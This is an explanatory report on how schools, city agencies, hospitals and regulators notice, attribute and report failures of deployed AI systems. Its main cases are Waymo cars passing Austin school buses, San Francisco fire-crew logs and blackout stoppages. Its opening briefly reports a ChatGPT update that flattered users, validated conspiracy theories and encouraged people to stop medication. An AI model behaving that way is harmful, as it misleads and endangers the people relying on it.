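# How schools, cities, hospitals and complaint systems detect failures of deployed AI

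## How a local observation becomes a report that someone acts on

In April 2025, ChatGPT users complained online that an update had made the chatbot validate conspiracy theories and encourage users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that OpenAI had not identified the problem beforehand and noticed it because so many users posted about it. Companies test AI systems before release, but some faults show only in use, and the people who see them first often have no connection with the company. Whether anyone corrects the fault then depends on what happens to their observations.

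The *developer* of an AI system is the organisation that builds it and can change it. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital that buys a model to read its scans. An *affected institution* is a local body that bears the effects of a system, whether or not it chose or uses it. The hospital is both a deployer and an affected institution, and it is in a fairly strong position because it signed a contract, can try the model on old scans, and can switch the model off. A fire department whose engines meet driverless cars in the street can do none of this. It has to persuade the developer, or an authority with power over the developer, to act. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that collects complaints about vehicles and can order recalls, is one such authority. In July 2026 its head told self-driving companies to deal quickly with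 a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reported that these were police, fire and ambulance vehicles.

### Six steps from fault to repair

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, and the software misses a type of wrist fracture in children because the developer trained it mostly on adults. Getting the fault fixed involves six steps, and the process can stop at any of them: the failure happens, someone notices it, someone attributes it to the AI system, someone reports it, someone combines the report with others, and a person or body with authority responds and checks that the fix works.

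If software misses a fracture on a child's X-ray and the bone heals by itself, the failure leaves no trace. Other failures are invisible in any single case. For example, an applicant rejected by a bank's algorithm cannot see that it accepted similar people of another race. To notice a failure, someone must know the right answer and have time to compare it with the software's. A radiologist may see the fracture on the same image, but if they are busy and correct the mistake without telling anyone, the software will keep making it.

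*Attribution* means establishing that a given AI system, and which version of it, caused the event. The child's parents will probably blame the doctor. Even specialists find this step hard. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, point out that a death during the use of a device may not have been caused by the device, and that even when it was, the AI component may have had nothing to do with it. In earlier crash reports to NHTSA, some companies misclassified their own products, recording driver-assistance systems as fully automated driving systems or the reverse.

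Reporting needs a *complaint channel*, a standing way for outsiders to tell someone who can act. The hospital's obvious channel is the developer's support desk, which may fix the problem for that hospital without telling other customers. A legal duty to pass reports on helps only as far as companies obey it. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes research that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some device makers submit incomplete, inaccurate or late information.

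If software misses forty fractures at a dozen hospitals, all in children, each miss looks like bad luck on its own. Someone can see that the software is probably at fault only if they have all forty reports in one place and in a form that allows comparison. In the ChatGPT case, social media brought the reports together by accident. Dai and colleagues note that this works for widespread problems that make entertaining posts, but works badly for a flaw that affects a small group of users.

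In the last step, a developer may correct the model, a hospital may stop using it, or a regulator may order a *recall*, the formal correction of a safety defect, which for software can be a remote update. The usual problem at this step is delay. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023), an audit of NHTSA's defect investigations by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that 26 of 27 sampled investigations from 2018 and 2019 had missed their target completion times. Preliminary evaluations, which should take 120 days, had stayed open for an average of 617. A fix can also fail, so NHTSA can open a recall query, in which investigators check whether an earlier recall covered enough vehicles and whether its remedy works. One such query, into power-steering failures in 2015 Chevrolet and GMC pickup trucks, ended with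 a new recall.

### Why developers miss failures

Developers monitor their systems after release, but a school or hospital can still notice a fault first, largely because a wrong output usually looks the same as a right one in the developer's records. A crash leaves an error message, but when software passes a broken wrist as healthy, the log shows only that it received an image and returned an answer. Detecting the mistake requires the correct answer, which is at the hospital, in the radiologist's own reading or in the child's second visit.

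Harm to people who do not use the system is even harder for its operators to see. A driverless car that holds up an ambulance may still deliver its own passenger on time and pleased with the ride. For this reason, Dai and colleagues count the relatives of a chatbot's users as people the system affects, and they count patients as well as the health workers who treat them.

AI systems are also used in local conditions that their developers never tested. Babic and colleagues explain that a medical model trained on one population can do badly in another, and that its accuracy can also fall over time at a single hospital, because the mix of patients changes or because the link between a patient's characteristics and the disease changes. No developer can test a model at every hospital in advance, and OpenAI could not have foreseen everything that people would ask ChatGPT.

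Companies also have a short-term financial reason not to look for safety defects, because they must disclose and repair any they find. Under US reporting rules for vehicles and medical devices, the deadline for reporting an event runs from when the company learns of it, which on its own rewards not looking. NHTSA weakens this incentive by defining "notice" of a crash so broadly that a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's unverified allegation triggers the duty to report, but this definition does not require companies to look for problems.

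Developers can detect some failures better than outsiders can, because they hold usage logs and version histories and can see every site at once. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), vehicles with automated driving systems typically carry several sensors and cameras and relatively advanced recording equipment, so their makers can usually describe a crash in detail. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a tool called Clio that sorts conversations into clusters to find uses nobody had anticipated. A developer may be able to establish that a fault began with a particular update and has since appeared in forty cities, while a fire captain has a time, a street corner and perhaps a photograph. The captain can't always get the missing details by asking, because NHTSA's crash-reporting order lets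 a company claim confidentiality for the name of the automation version, whether the car was operating within the conditions its designers intended, and the written account of what happened. Attribution tends to need both parties, since the outsider often knows that the output was wrong and the developer knows what produced it.

### Signals, rates and proof

*Passive surveillance* means waiting for people to send in reports. *Active surveillance* means looking for failures by a set procedure, such as reviewing all the footage from a camera or running a model on a hospital's own past records. The FDA's public database of medical device reports, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), and NHTSA's collection of complaints from vehicle owners are both passive. Passive surveillance costs little, covers a whole country, and can turn up failures that nobody thought to look for.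 Its main weakness is that an absence of reports may mean either that the product works or that nobody bothered to report a failure. Active surveillance takes staff time and finds little outside its own procedure, but it can measure how often failures occur, because a reviewer who checks 1,000 scans and finds errors in 30 also knows that the other 970 passed the check.

Multiple reports can yield a *signal*, a pattern that justifies investigation but does not yet prove a fault. In the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, officials investigate a possible link when reports of a condition, such as inflammation of the heart muscle after a Covid-19 vaccination, exceed the background level. The excess does not show that the vaccine caused any particular case. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA likewise warns that a device report does not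 by itself show that the device caused or contributed to the harm.

Calculating a failure rate from reports requires an *exposure count*, the number of times people used the system. Twenty correct complaints about a model mean that it failed on at least 2 per cent of scans if it has read 1,000, but at least 0.002 per cent if it has read a million. These rates are minimums because of *under-reporting*, the share of real failures that nobody reports, which is usually unknown. That share can also change. *Stimulated reporting*, a rise in reports caused by publicity, can make a steady failure rate look like a worsening one.

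Neither of the two big American systems records how much each product is used. The FDA warns that MAUDE cannot show how common a problem is, partly because it lacks information on how often people use each device. NHTSA has declined to add fleet mileage to its crash reports, saying the scheme is an "early-warning mechanism" and was never meant to support comparisons between products. That choice is defensible for a regulator, which can demand the mileage once it opens an investigation, but for everyone else a ranking of products by number of reports is close to worthless.

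### Who must report, and who may

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires the manufacturers and operators that the agency names to report certain crashes on public roads. It applies if an automated driving system (which does all the driving, at least under some conditions) or a Level 2 driver-assistance system (which steers and controls speed while a human supervises) was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The company must report within five calendar days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an air bag deploys, or if a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away, and most less serious crashes with property damage go into a monthly report. Late or untruthful reporting can cost a company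 up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order covered 106 companies in May 2026 and does not require consumers to report. Separately, federal law requires manufacturers to notify NHTSA of safety defects. Owners can choose to submit a complaint form, and anyone can file a defect petition, a formal request for an investigation that the agency must grant or deny within 120 days.

For medical devices, the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out duties for both companies and hospitals. A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if the malfunction recurred. The limit drops to five working days when action is needed against an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Importers have a similar duty for deaths and serious injuries, but report malfunctions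 only to the manufacturer. Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient facilities are "user facilities", which have ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer (or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown). They may report malfunctions but do not have to. Physicians' offices and school nurses' offices are not user facilities, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021). Health professionals, patients and consumers can report voluntarily, as the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* (MAUDE) explains. The FDA receives over two million device reports a year in total, and its plans for 2026 included replacing MAUDE with a combined system that also covers drugs, vaccines and food.

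Both sets of rules are built around visible harm, so they don't cover much of what local institutions are well placed to see. Austin's school district found on its own bus cameras that driverless cars were passing stopped school buses. If a car does this without hitting anything, there is no crash to report under NHTSA's order. NHTSA has rejected mandatory reporting of near misses because it would add to the burden on companies, but the agency can still investigate incidents without a crash if it hears of them. In the X-ray example, if the radiologist catches the fracture in time, the error is at most a malfunction, which the hospital does not have to report. It may not even be a malfunction in the usual sense. Babic and colleagues argue that the category suits hardware but is a poor fit for a model that performs well overall but badly for one racial group, or one that becomes less accurate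 as the patients change.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show how well outside detection works. A single case, like that of the Austin buses, can show that a local body caught a failure and how the news travelled, but not how often this happens, because a failure that nobody caught leaves no case to study. Studies inside institutions, above all hospitals that test a model on their own patients, can measure how often the model fails at one site and how many of those failures the staff had noticed. Analyses of complaint databases show which reports reach a regulator and in what condition. Researchers compare complaints with an independent record of the same problem to find out which people's problems never reach the regulator. Statistical theory sets limits on what anyone can infer when either the exposure count or the reporting rate is missing. Most of the strong evidence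 concerns vehicles and medical devices, which have an identifiable maker and a regulator that compels reports. It is less certain to apply to general-purpose AI, the models behind chatbots and agents, because the same model can be part of many products and people use it in ways that no specification lists.

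## Schools: the case of driverless cars and Austin's school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in Austin, Atlanta and other American cities. During the 2025–26 school year, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, with red lights flashing and stop arms (folding signs on the side of the bus) extended. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) recorded 25 of these passes on its own cameras, and its evidence reached two federal agencies. Few cases of a local body detecting an AI failure are as well documented in public.

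Waymo writes the driving software, owns the cars and operates the service, so it is both developer and deployer. The district is an affected institution, since it had no contract with Waymo and no say in where the taxis went. The city could do little to help, because Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017 (Texas Tribune, 2026). The district did have video, lawyers and its own police department.

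### From a news video to a recall

The investigation began with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car with no safety operator approaching a bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and drove away down the left side past the extended stop arm.

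NHTSA learned of this from a news report. When it opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, it had counted one incident. The agency screens owners' complaints for patterns, but it had received no complaints from the public. It had also received nothing from Waymo, and its reporting order does not cover a pass without a crash. NHTSA still thought it very likely that there had been other cases, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

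FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Atlanta incident prompted the Austin district to check its own bus footage, which showed similar violations. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to ticket motorists who pass them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 that the bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo and that the police discovered the violations only when they looked at the video.

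The drivers' silence is understandable. Motorists illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, or about 13 times per bus. Waymo's cars had done so 19 times by late November, across 519 buses, so most drivers had seen no such passes and hardly any can have seen more than one or two. To a driver, a single illegal pass by a Waymo looked like any other violation. The pattern was visible only in the pooled footage, which had been accumulating for weeks before anyone searched it for Waymo cars.

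On 20 November the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listing the 19 passes, an average of one and a half a week since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and declined.

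The five late passes were weaker evidence than the district took them to be, because Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November and some of the cars involved may not have received it yet. The next pass, on 1 December, is much harder to excuse because every car had been running the new software for two weeks by then. The bus had also stood with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo went by, according to a district statement quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

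Meanwhile the district's letter had reached NHTSA. On 24 November the head of its defects office wrote to Waymo, citing the district's 19 incidents. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked whether the company would suspend service during school runs as requested, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned to file a recall for that fix. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later, on 2 December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company announced the recall on 5 December, saying its recent fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service. Waymo formally filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The sequence suggests that the district's letter caused the recall or at least hastened it, although Waymo does not mention the letter in its own chronology.

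### What Waymo said had gone wrong

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a conflict between two parts of the driving software. Waymo had long programmed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' next moves. Afterward, a car waiting correctly behind or opposite a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The fix gave staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm priority over clearing the way.

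Nobody outside Waymo could have worked this out from video, but Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, described the behaviour well. He told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, which roughly fits a car that stops, then moves off because its software has classified it as being in the way. He also said that some cars did not stop at all.

It is uncertain whether outsiders detected the problem before Waymo did. Waymo says that its field monitoring picked up the earliest known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. The Atlanta pass happened on the same day, but that car came to a stop, so the two may be different events. Waymo recognised the September event as the start of the problem only in hindsight. Its engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which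 its cars passed buses, and a company committee approved the fix on 30 October. The filing does not explain what prompted the analysis. It could have been the monitoring, the Atlanta video, NHTSA's questions or the tickets, the earliest of which was for a pass on 25 September. Pickford told the Texas Tribune that Waymo must have known what its cars were doing because it paid every ticket on time, and that the November update came after it met with the district. But the payments show only that somebody in the company handled the tickets, not that an engineer saw them.

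On 3 December, NHTSA requested the missing information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which instructed Waymo to state how it had first learned of each incident and, if from an outside source, through what mechanism. The answers would show how much the district's cameras had added to Waymo's monitoring. If Waymo's and the district's lists of incidents were reasonably independent, statisticians could also estimate how many passes both had missed.

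The counts of passes also disagree. The district had counted 19 illegal passes by 20 November, whatever their cause. Three weeks later, Waymo reported 12 citations, counting only those it could attribute to one defect. So at least seven of the district's passes were missing from Waymo's figure, either because something else had caused them or because Waymo had no citation for them. Even a recall that completely fixed the defect might therefore not stop all the illegal passes.

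Every affected car already had the new software by 17 November, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. It was useful because Waymo had to put on public record what the defect was, which software versions contained it and the date it was fixed. Anyone with later footage could then check whether the defect was really gone by then.

### What happened after the fix

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. On 19 December a bus camera recorded a Waymo moving through an opposing lane as a child got ready to cross the street to the bus, according to Education Week (2026). By the middle of January the district had counted 24 violations in total.

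The pass of 12 January 2026 is the best understood, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, looked into it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report of 3 March, reconstructs the event from video. Shortly before eight in the morning, a bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, a five-lane road with no median. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee who advises the cars when the software is unsure, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car went by. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, as did the car behind it, but nobody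 was hit.

In this pass, the software had stopped the car and sent the right question to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Changing how the software ranks its priorities could not have prevented that. The district was right that Waymo had not solved the problem, but it could not have learned from its footage that the cause was now different, because on the bus's camera this pass would look much like the ones in the autumn. NHTSA had seen the possibility earlier, and in the first item of its December request it asked what part remote assistance played when a Waymo met a stopped bus.

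Two days later another Waymo passed an Austin school bus, this one on a special-needs route. After that the district's count nearly stopped rising. The district had issued 25 tickets by early March.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported NHTSA's central finding that most of the incidents it identified happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete.

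The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix does not prove that the fix failed. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months when Waymo finished replacing it. Almost a year then passed before the query opened, including eight or nine months of school. If the cars drove as much as before and the fix halved the rate at which they passed stopped buses, most of the incidents would still have come after it. To tell a useless fix from a partial one, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped bus in each period. The agency can justify its query without a rate, however, because a recall is supposed to remove a defect entirely.

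In Austin's own figures, by contrast, 19 of the district's 25 passes had happened by 20 November. So NHTSA's majority probably comes from incidents in other cities or ones that Waymo disclosed from its own records. NHTSA also defined incidents broadly, counting passes of a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm. Outsiders cannot check because the agency has kept both the total and the manufacturer's count confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The same article could not explain why NHTSA's filing lists only eight citations from the Austin district.

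### Are the cars worse than human drivers?

Waymo has responded to critics by saying that its cars are safer than human drivers, that the defect caused no collisions, and that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

Neither the district nor NHTSA has reported that a Waymo struck a child while passing a stopped bus, so the claim about collisions stands. A Waymo did hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, but NHTSA (2026) is investigating that collision separately. The absence of injuries in a few dozen passes is weak evidence of safety. Most human drivers who pass a stopped school bus don't hit anyone either, and the law forbids it because a rare collision may kill a child.

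*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the claim about citations as a statement by the company, and Bot Mutiny could not verify it. Even if it is true, the months since March include a long summer holiday. More importantly, a car gets a citation only when a camera records it or a police officer sees it, so the statement covers passes in places like Austin but not in cities whose buses have no cameras. The claim is also compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the later incidents may have happened between November and March, or nobody may have issued a ticket for them.

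Waymo told CBS News that its cars had achieved a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, independently supports the general point. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only because Waymo, unlike its competitors, volunteers its driverless mileage. But a fleet can crash less than people do and still be worse around school buses, particularly when one release has given every car the same fault. On school buses specifically, Waymo described a goal, saying it was "invested in demonstrating" performance better than that of human drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

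Waymo's 25 passes are well under 1 per cent of the 7,000 or so illegal passes of Austin's school buses each year. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, four of whom went by while the Waymo was waiting. But Waymo had only a little over 100 cars in Austin. Another article in School Transportation News compares the rates per vehicle. It finds that one in four Waymos had illegally passed a bus, against one in 263 ordinary vehicles in greater Austin, which makes Waymo's rate 65 times higher.

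That figure is no better, because a taxi is on the road all day. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's fleet at roughly 2,000 cars driving two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per car, which is four or five times what a typical private car covers. Adjusting for mileage alone lowers the ratio from 65 to about 14. Excluding the many vehicles among greater Austin's 2.1 million that never go near the district's buses would lower it further, but nobody knows by how much. These calculations do not show that Waymo was worse than human drivers, but they don't support the idea that it was better either.

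Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would require knowing how many times each met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number, car by car, in its December request. Waymo probably has a good estimate, because it was tracking the rate of passes in October and its safety board looked at rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but its filing gives neither rate. The number for human drivers is missing altogether, because the stop-arm cameras are meant to record vehicles that fail to stop and don't count those that stop properly.

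Pickford had a different complaint, telling the Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". School Transportation News puts the share of ticketed drivers who reoffend at 1 per cent. The comparison has some merit, though it is a little unfair to Waymo because one company answers for the driving of a hundred cars. A $300 fine is enough to change a person's habits, but changing a fleet requires the news to reach engineers who can find the cause, write a correction and test it. In this case the first attempt took from late September to mid-November.

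### Why the cameras caught it

Austin ISD had bought its bus cameras to catch human motorists, and they were running on every bus before Waymo released the faulty software. This matters because no school district would have paid to film 519 buses just in case a robotaxi drove unsafely, and because a system aimed at all drivers does not depend on anyone suspecting the right company. But the district searched its footage only after a news story from another state showed it what to look for, so the discovery needed both active surveillance and a lucky tip.

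Attribution is usually the hardest step, but here it took almost no effort. A number plate can be traced to a registered owner, and Waymo owns all of its cars. With the time and place from the ticket, the company could look up the car's logs and software version. The district never had to prove that software was driving, or which software. A hospital that suspects a model is missing fractures, or a parent who suspects a chatbot gave a child bad advice, has nothing like a number plate to trace.

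The district also had a rule that anyone can apply. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its signals, and a police officer can see on video whether a car did. Waymo could dispute little about what had happened, and instead disputed how dangerous it was. The rule would be less clear in some other places, because states differ on whether traffic must stop on four-lane roads and roads with medians, according to Education Week.

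Most outsiders who report a problem cannot check a developer's assurance that it has been fixed. The district could, because the same cameras on its buses kept recording under the same rule. This check was probably its most useful contribution. Waymo may well have found the original fault by itself, but it announced in December that its fixes were sufficient, and the videos of 1 December, 19 December and 12 January showed that they were not.

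A single success cannot establish which of these conditions were necessary. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, calls the videos "the tip of an iceberg" because he believes many similar failures escape notice, including in places without cameras on their buses. He is very likely right that there are more, since Waymo was running the same software across its fleet and a camera on a bus does not change how the car drives. Their number is hard to estimate because, although public schools in Atlanta recorded six passes, most of the other cities where Waymo operates have no public count.

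### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

Schools also deploy AI systems that they buy themselves, and have more control over these than over driverless cars. In October 2025, a system that looks for guns in security-camera video flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding an empty bag of crisps. The school system's security staff looked at the image, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise it had been cancelled and told the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police handcuffed and searched the boy before finding that he had no weapon. Omnilert, the company behind the detection system, maintained that it had worked as intended because its task was to pass possible threats to people for checking.

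Staff here detected the error within minutes, without cameras on buses, a tip from Atlanta or a federal agency. They knew the right answer as soon as they looked, they knew which product had raised the alarm, and the school system could change its procedures or end the contract without asking anyone. But the correct finding did not get from one office to another. Schools can detect only false alarms this easily. Each one appears on somebody's screen, so a school that keeps its alerts can count the false ones. If the software misses a real gun in a student's hand, it sends no alert, and unless someone sees the gun, the school will have no reason to think anything went wrong.

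## City agencies: emergency logs, audits and complaint lines

San Francisco's firefighters noticed that driverless cars were going wrong because the cars got in the way of their work. On 24 January 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, came quickly towards a crew putting out an outdoor fire and stopped on their hose. The crew could not move it. They took several minutes to reach an operator through the car's intercom, and several more to get the car off the hose. Firefighters reported such events as "Unusual Occurrences" until June, when the department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

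Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, published the 55 of these short reports that the department had by 8 August, most of them written since May. On 7 June a driverless car blocked Engine 2 inside its station, and it took more than eight minutes to switch the car to a mode in which someone could move it. On 14 July a Cruise car blocked both places from which a truck could have raised its ladder to a burning apartment building with people inside. The busiest day, with four reports, was 21 March, when a windstorm was bringing down trees all over the city.

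Fire crews are good witnesses to failures of driverless cars because they know where a car should not be and can usually read the company's name on its side, and the dispatch record gives the time. They also saw a kind of failure that federal crash reports mostly leave out. The log's weakness is that it depends on someone finding time to write in it.

### What the state did with the record

On 7 August 2023 San Francisco presented its evidence to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state and was about to decide whether Cruise and Waymo could charge for rides across the city at all hours. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, reported about 50 written fire department reports that year and almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless service began. They thought the 600 were probably a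 fraction of the total but could not estimate the total, because the companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly and no California regulator collected the figures. Waymo said at the same meeting that it had trained more than 900 of the city's police and firefighters. The city replied that the cars needed the training, and so did the companies' remote advisers. Both companies had cited errors by these advisers when they reviewed a sample of incidents.

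Three days later the commission approved the expansion by 3 votes to 1 (Fortune, 2023). The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), on Cruise, called the incidents concerning and accepted that near misses may be "important leading indicators" of serious ones. But it held that "these anecdotes do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change the outcome. The commission's rules required Cruise to file a complete passenger safety plan but set no standard for how its cars performed. Cruise had similarly argued that its cars' technical performance was a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. In a statement that Rep. Kevin Mullin (2023) republished, the company added that it followed its regulators' reporting requirements and reported more road data than is reported for most vehicles.

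The commission had a point about the statistics. San Francisco had also tried to show that Cruise's cars were in more injury crashes than human drivers, but it used only six months of data and an estimated 790,000 miles, which is far too little to settle the question. The fire reports supported a more modest claim, that the cars sometimes blocked fire engines and drove over hoses, and that remote staff could take many minutes to move the cars. A handful of careful reports is enough to establish that, so 55 reports describing the same few kinds of interference were clear evidence of a problem. The city could not calculate how often the cars interfered because the companies held the numbers and the commission had not yet asked for them.

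A week after the vote, a fire truck on its way to an emergency hit a Cruise car in an intersection, and the car's passenger went to hospital. Cruise agreed to take half its San Francisco cars off the road immediately (Hetzner, 2023, *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's*). The crash does not prove that the log was right, since Cruise said its car had entered on a green light, and fire trucks also hit cars with human drivers. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, not because of the log.

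The log may have had a more lasting effect on what data the state collects. In November 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission (2024) began requiring companies to report "stoppage events", in which a car gets stuck. The city had been asking for such figures since early 2023, but commission staff proposed new reporting in May of that year, before most of the fire department's evidence reached the commissioners. The proposal took about 18 months to become a rule. Companies can claim confidentiality for what they report, so San Francisco still cannot see the details of Waymo's stoppages.

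### Two records of one blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Large numbers of Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. Waymo first claimed that its count of the failures was confidential but then released it, so this is one of the few cases where anyone can compare a city's record of AI failures with the developer's.

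The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among 829 cars between noon and 11 p.m., so the city recorded about one incident for every 38 stops. This ratio doesn't show what share of failures the city missed, because a quarter of its incidents involved several cars and Waymo's total includes cars that were simply waiting in traffic. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. At most 64 required someone to fetch the car, and some of those cars were parked out of the way.

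Waymo's record had gaps as well. The company said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, but the city had documents for at least four such incidents. Waymo also declined to speculate about the effect on emergency crews, which the city knew most about. One ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. In an earlier failure of the hotline, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

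Only Waymo could explain why its cars had stopped. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. At about 5 p.m. these requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at intersections. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to notify its cars that a whole district has lost power. It seems the company could have taken both measures earlier, but nobody outside it could have proposed them without knowing about the queue of requests.

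The city acknowledges that its records are limited. In seven of the 42 incidents, a Waymo was reported blocking a bus or tram, but transit operators filed only three reports. Staff were busy keeping the buses running, and controllers described more incidents aloud than anyone wrote down. Under-reporting in a log like this is probably worst in an emergency, when the most cars fail and the failures matter most, so the rise from six incidents to 42 likely understates the real increase.

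### Austin's list and the limits of city powers

Austin has tracked incidents with driverless cars since July 2023. By December 2024 its list held 73 complaints, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). Fire and police officials made 31 of them, and residents or city employees made the rest. The city classed nearly 30 per cent as near misses. Cruise accounted for 53 complaints, but it is hard to tell whose cars were worse without each company's mileage.

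The list is now a public dashboard, which staff update weekly from other departments' reports and from calls to 311, the city services number. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* warns that nobody validates the reports and that they include only what people tell the city directly. This makes the dashboard weaker evidence than the school district's bus videos, which anyone could check, but it covers many more kinds of failure.

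Some of the best-known Texas incidents of 2026 became public in other ways. A Waymo obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, according to Audacy's *As autonomous vehicles face growing scrutiny, Tesla, Waymo report new Austin crashes*. In Dallas County, a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it away because it was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion. The public learned of this from the deputy's body camera footage, which DeLatte (2026) described that June in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. Like the school-bus footage, such video exists even if no one fills in a form.

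Austin and Dallas could do little with what they knew because of the state's ban on city regulation. A September 2023 memo from Austin's transport department, reported by the Austin Monitor, described a task force that would coordinate with the companies and share concerns with cities such as San Francisco and Phoenix. In 2026, the state brought in rules requiring licences and emergency response plans, after incidents in which robotaxis had blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

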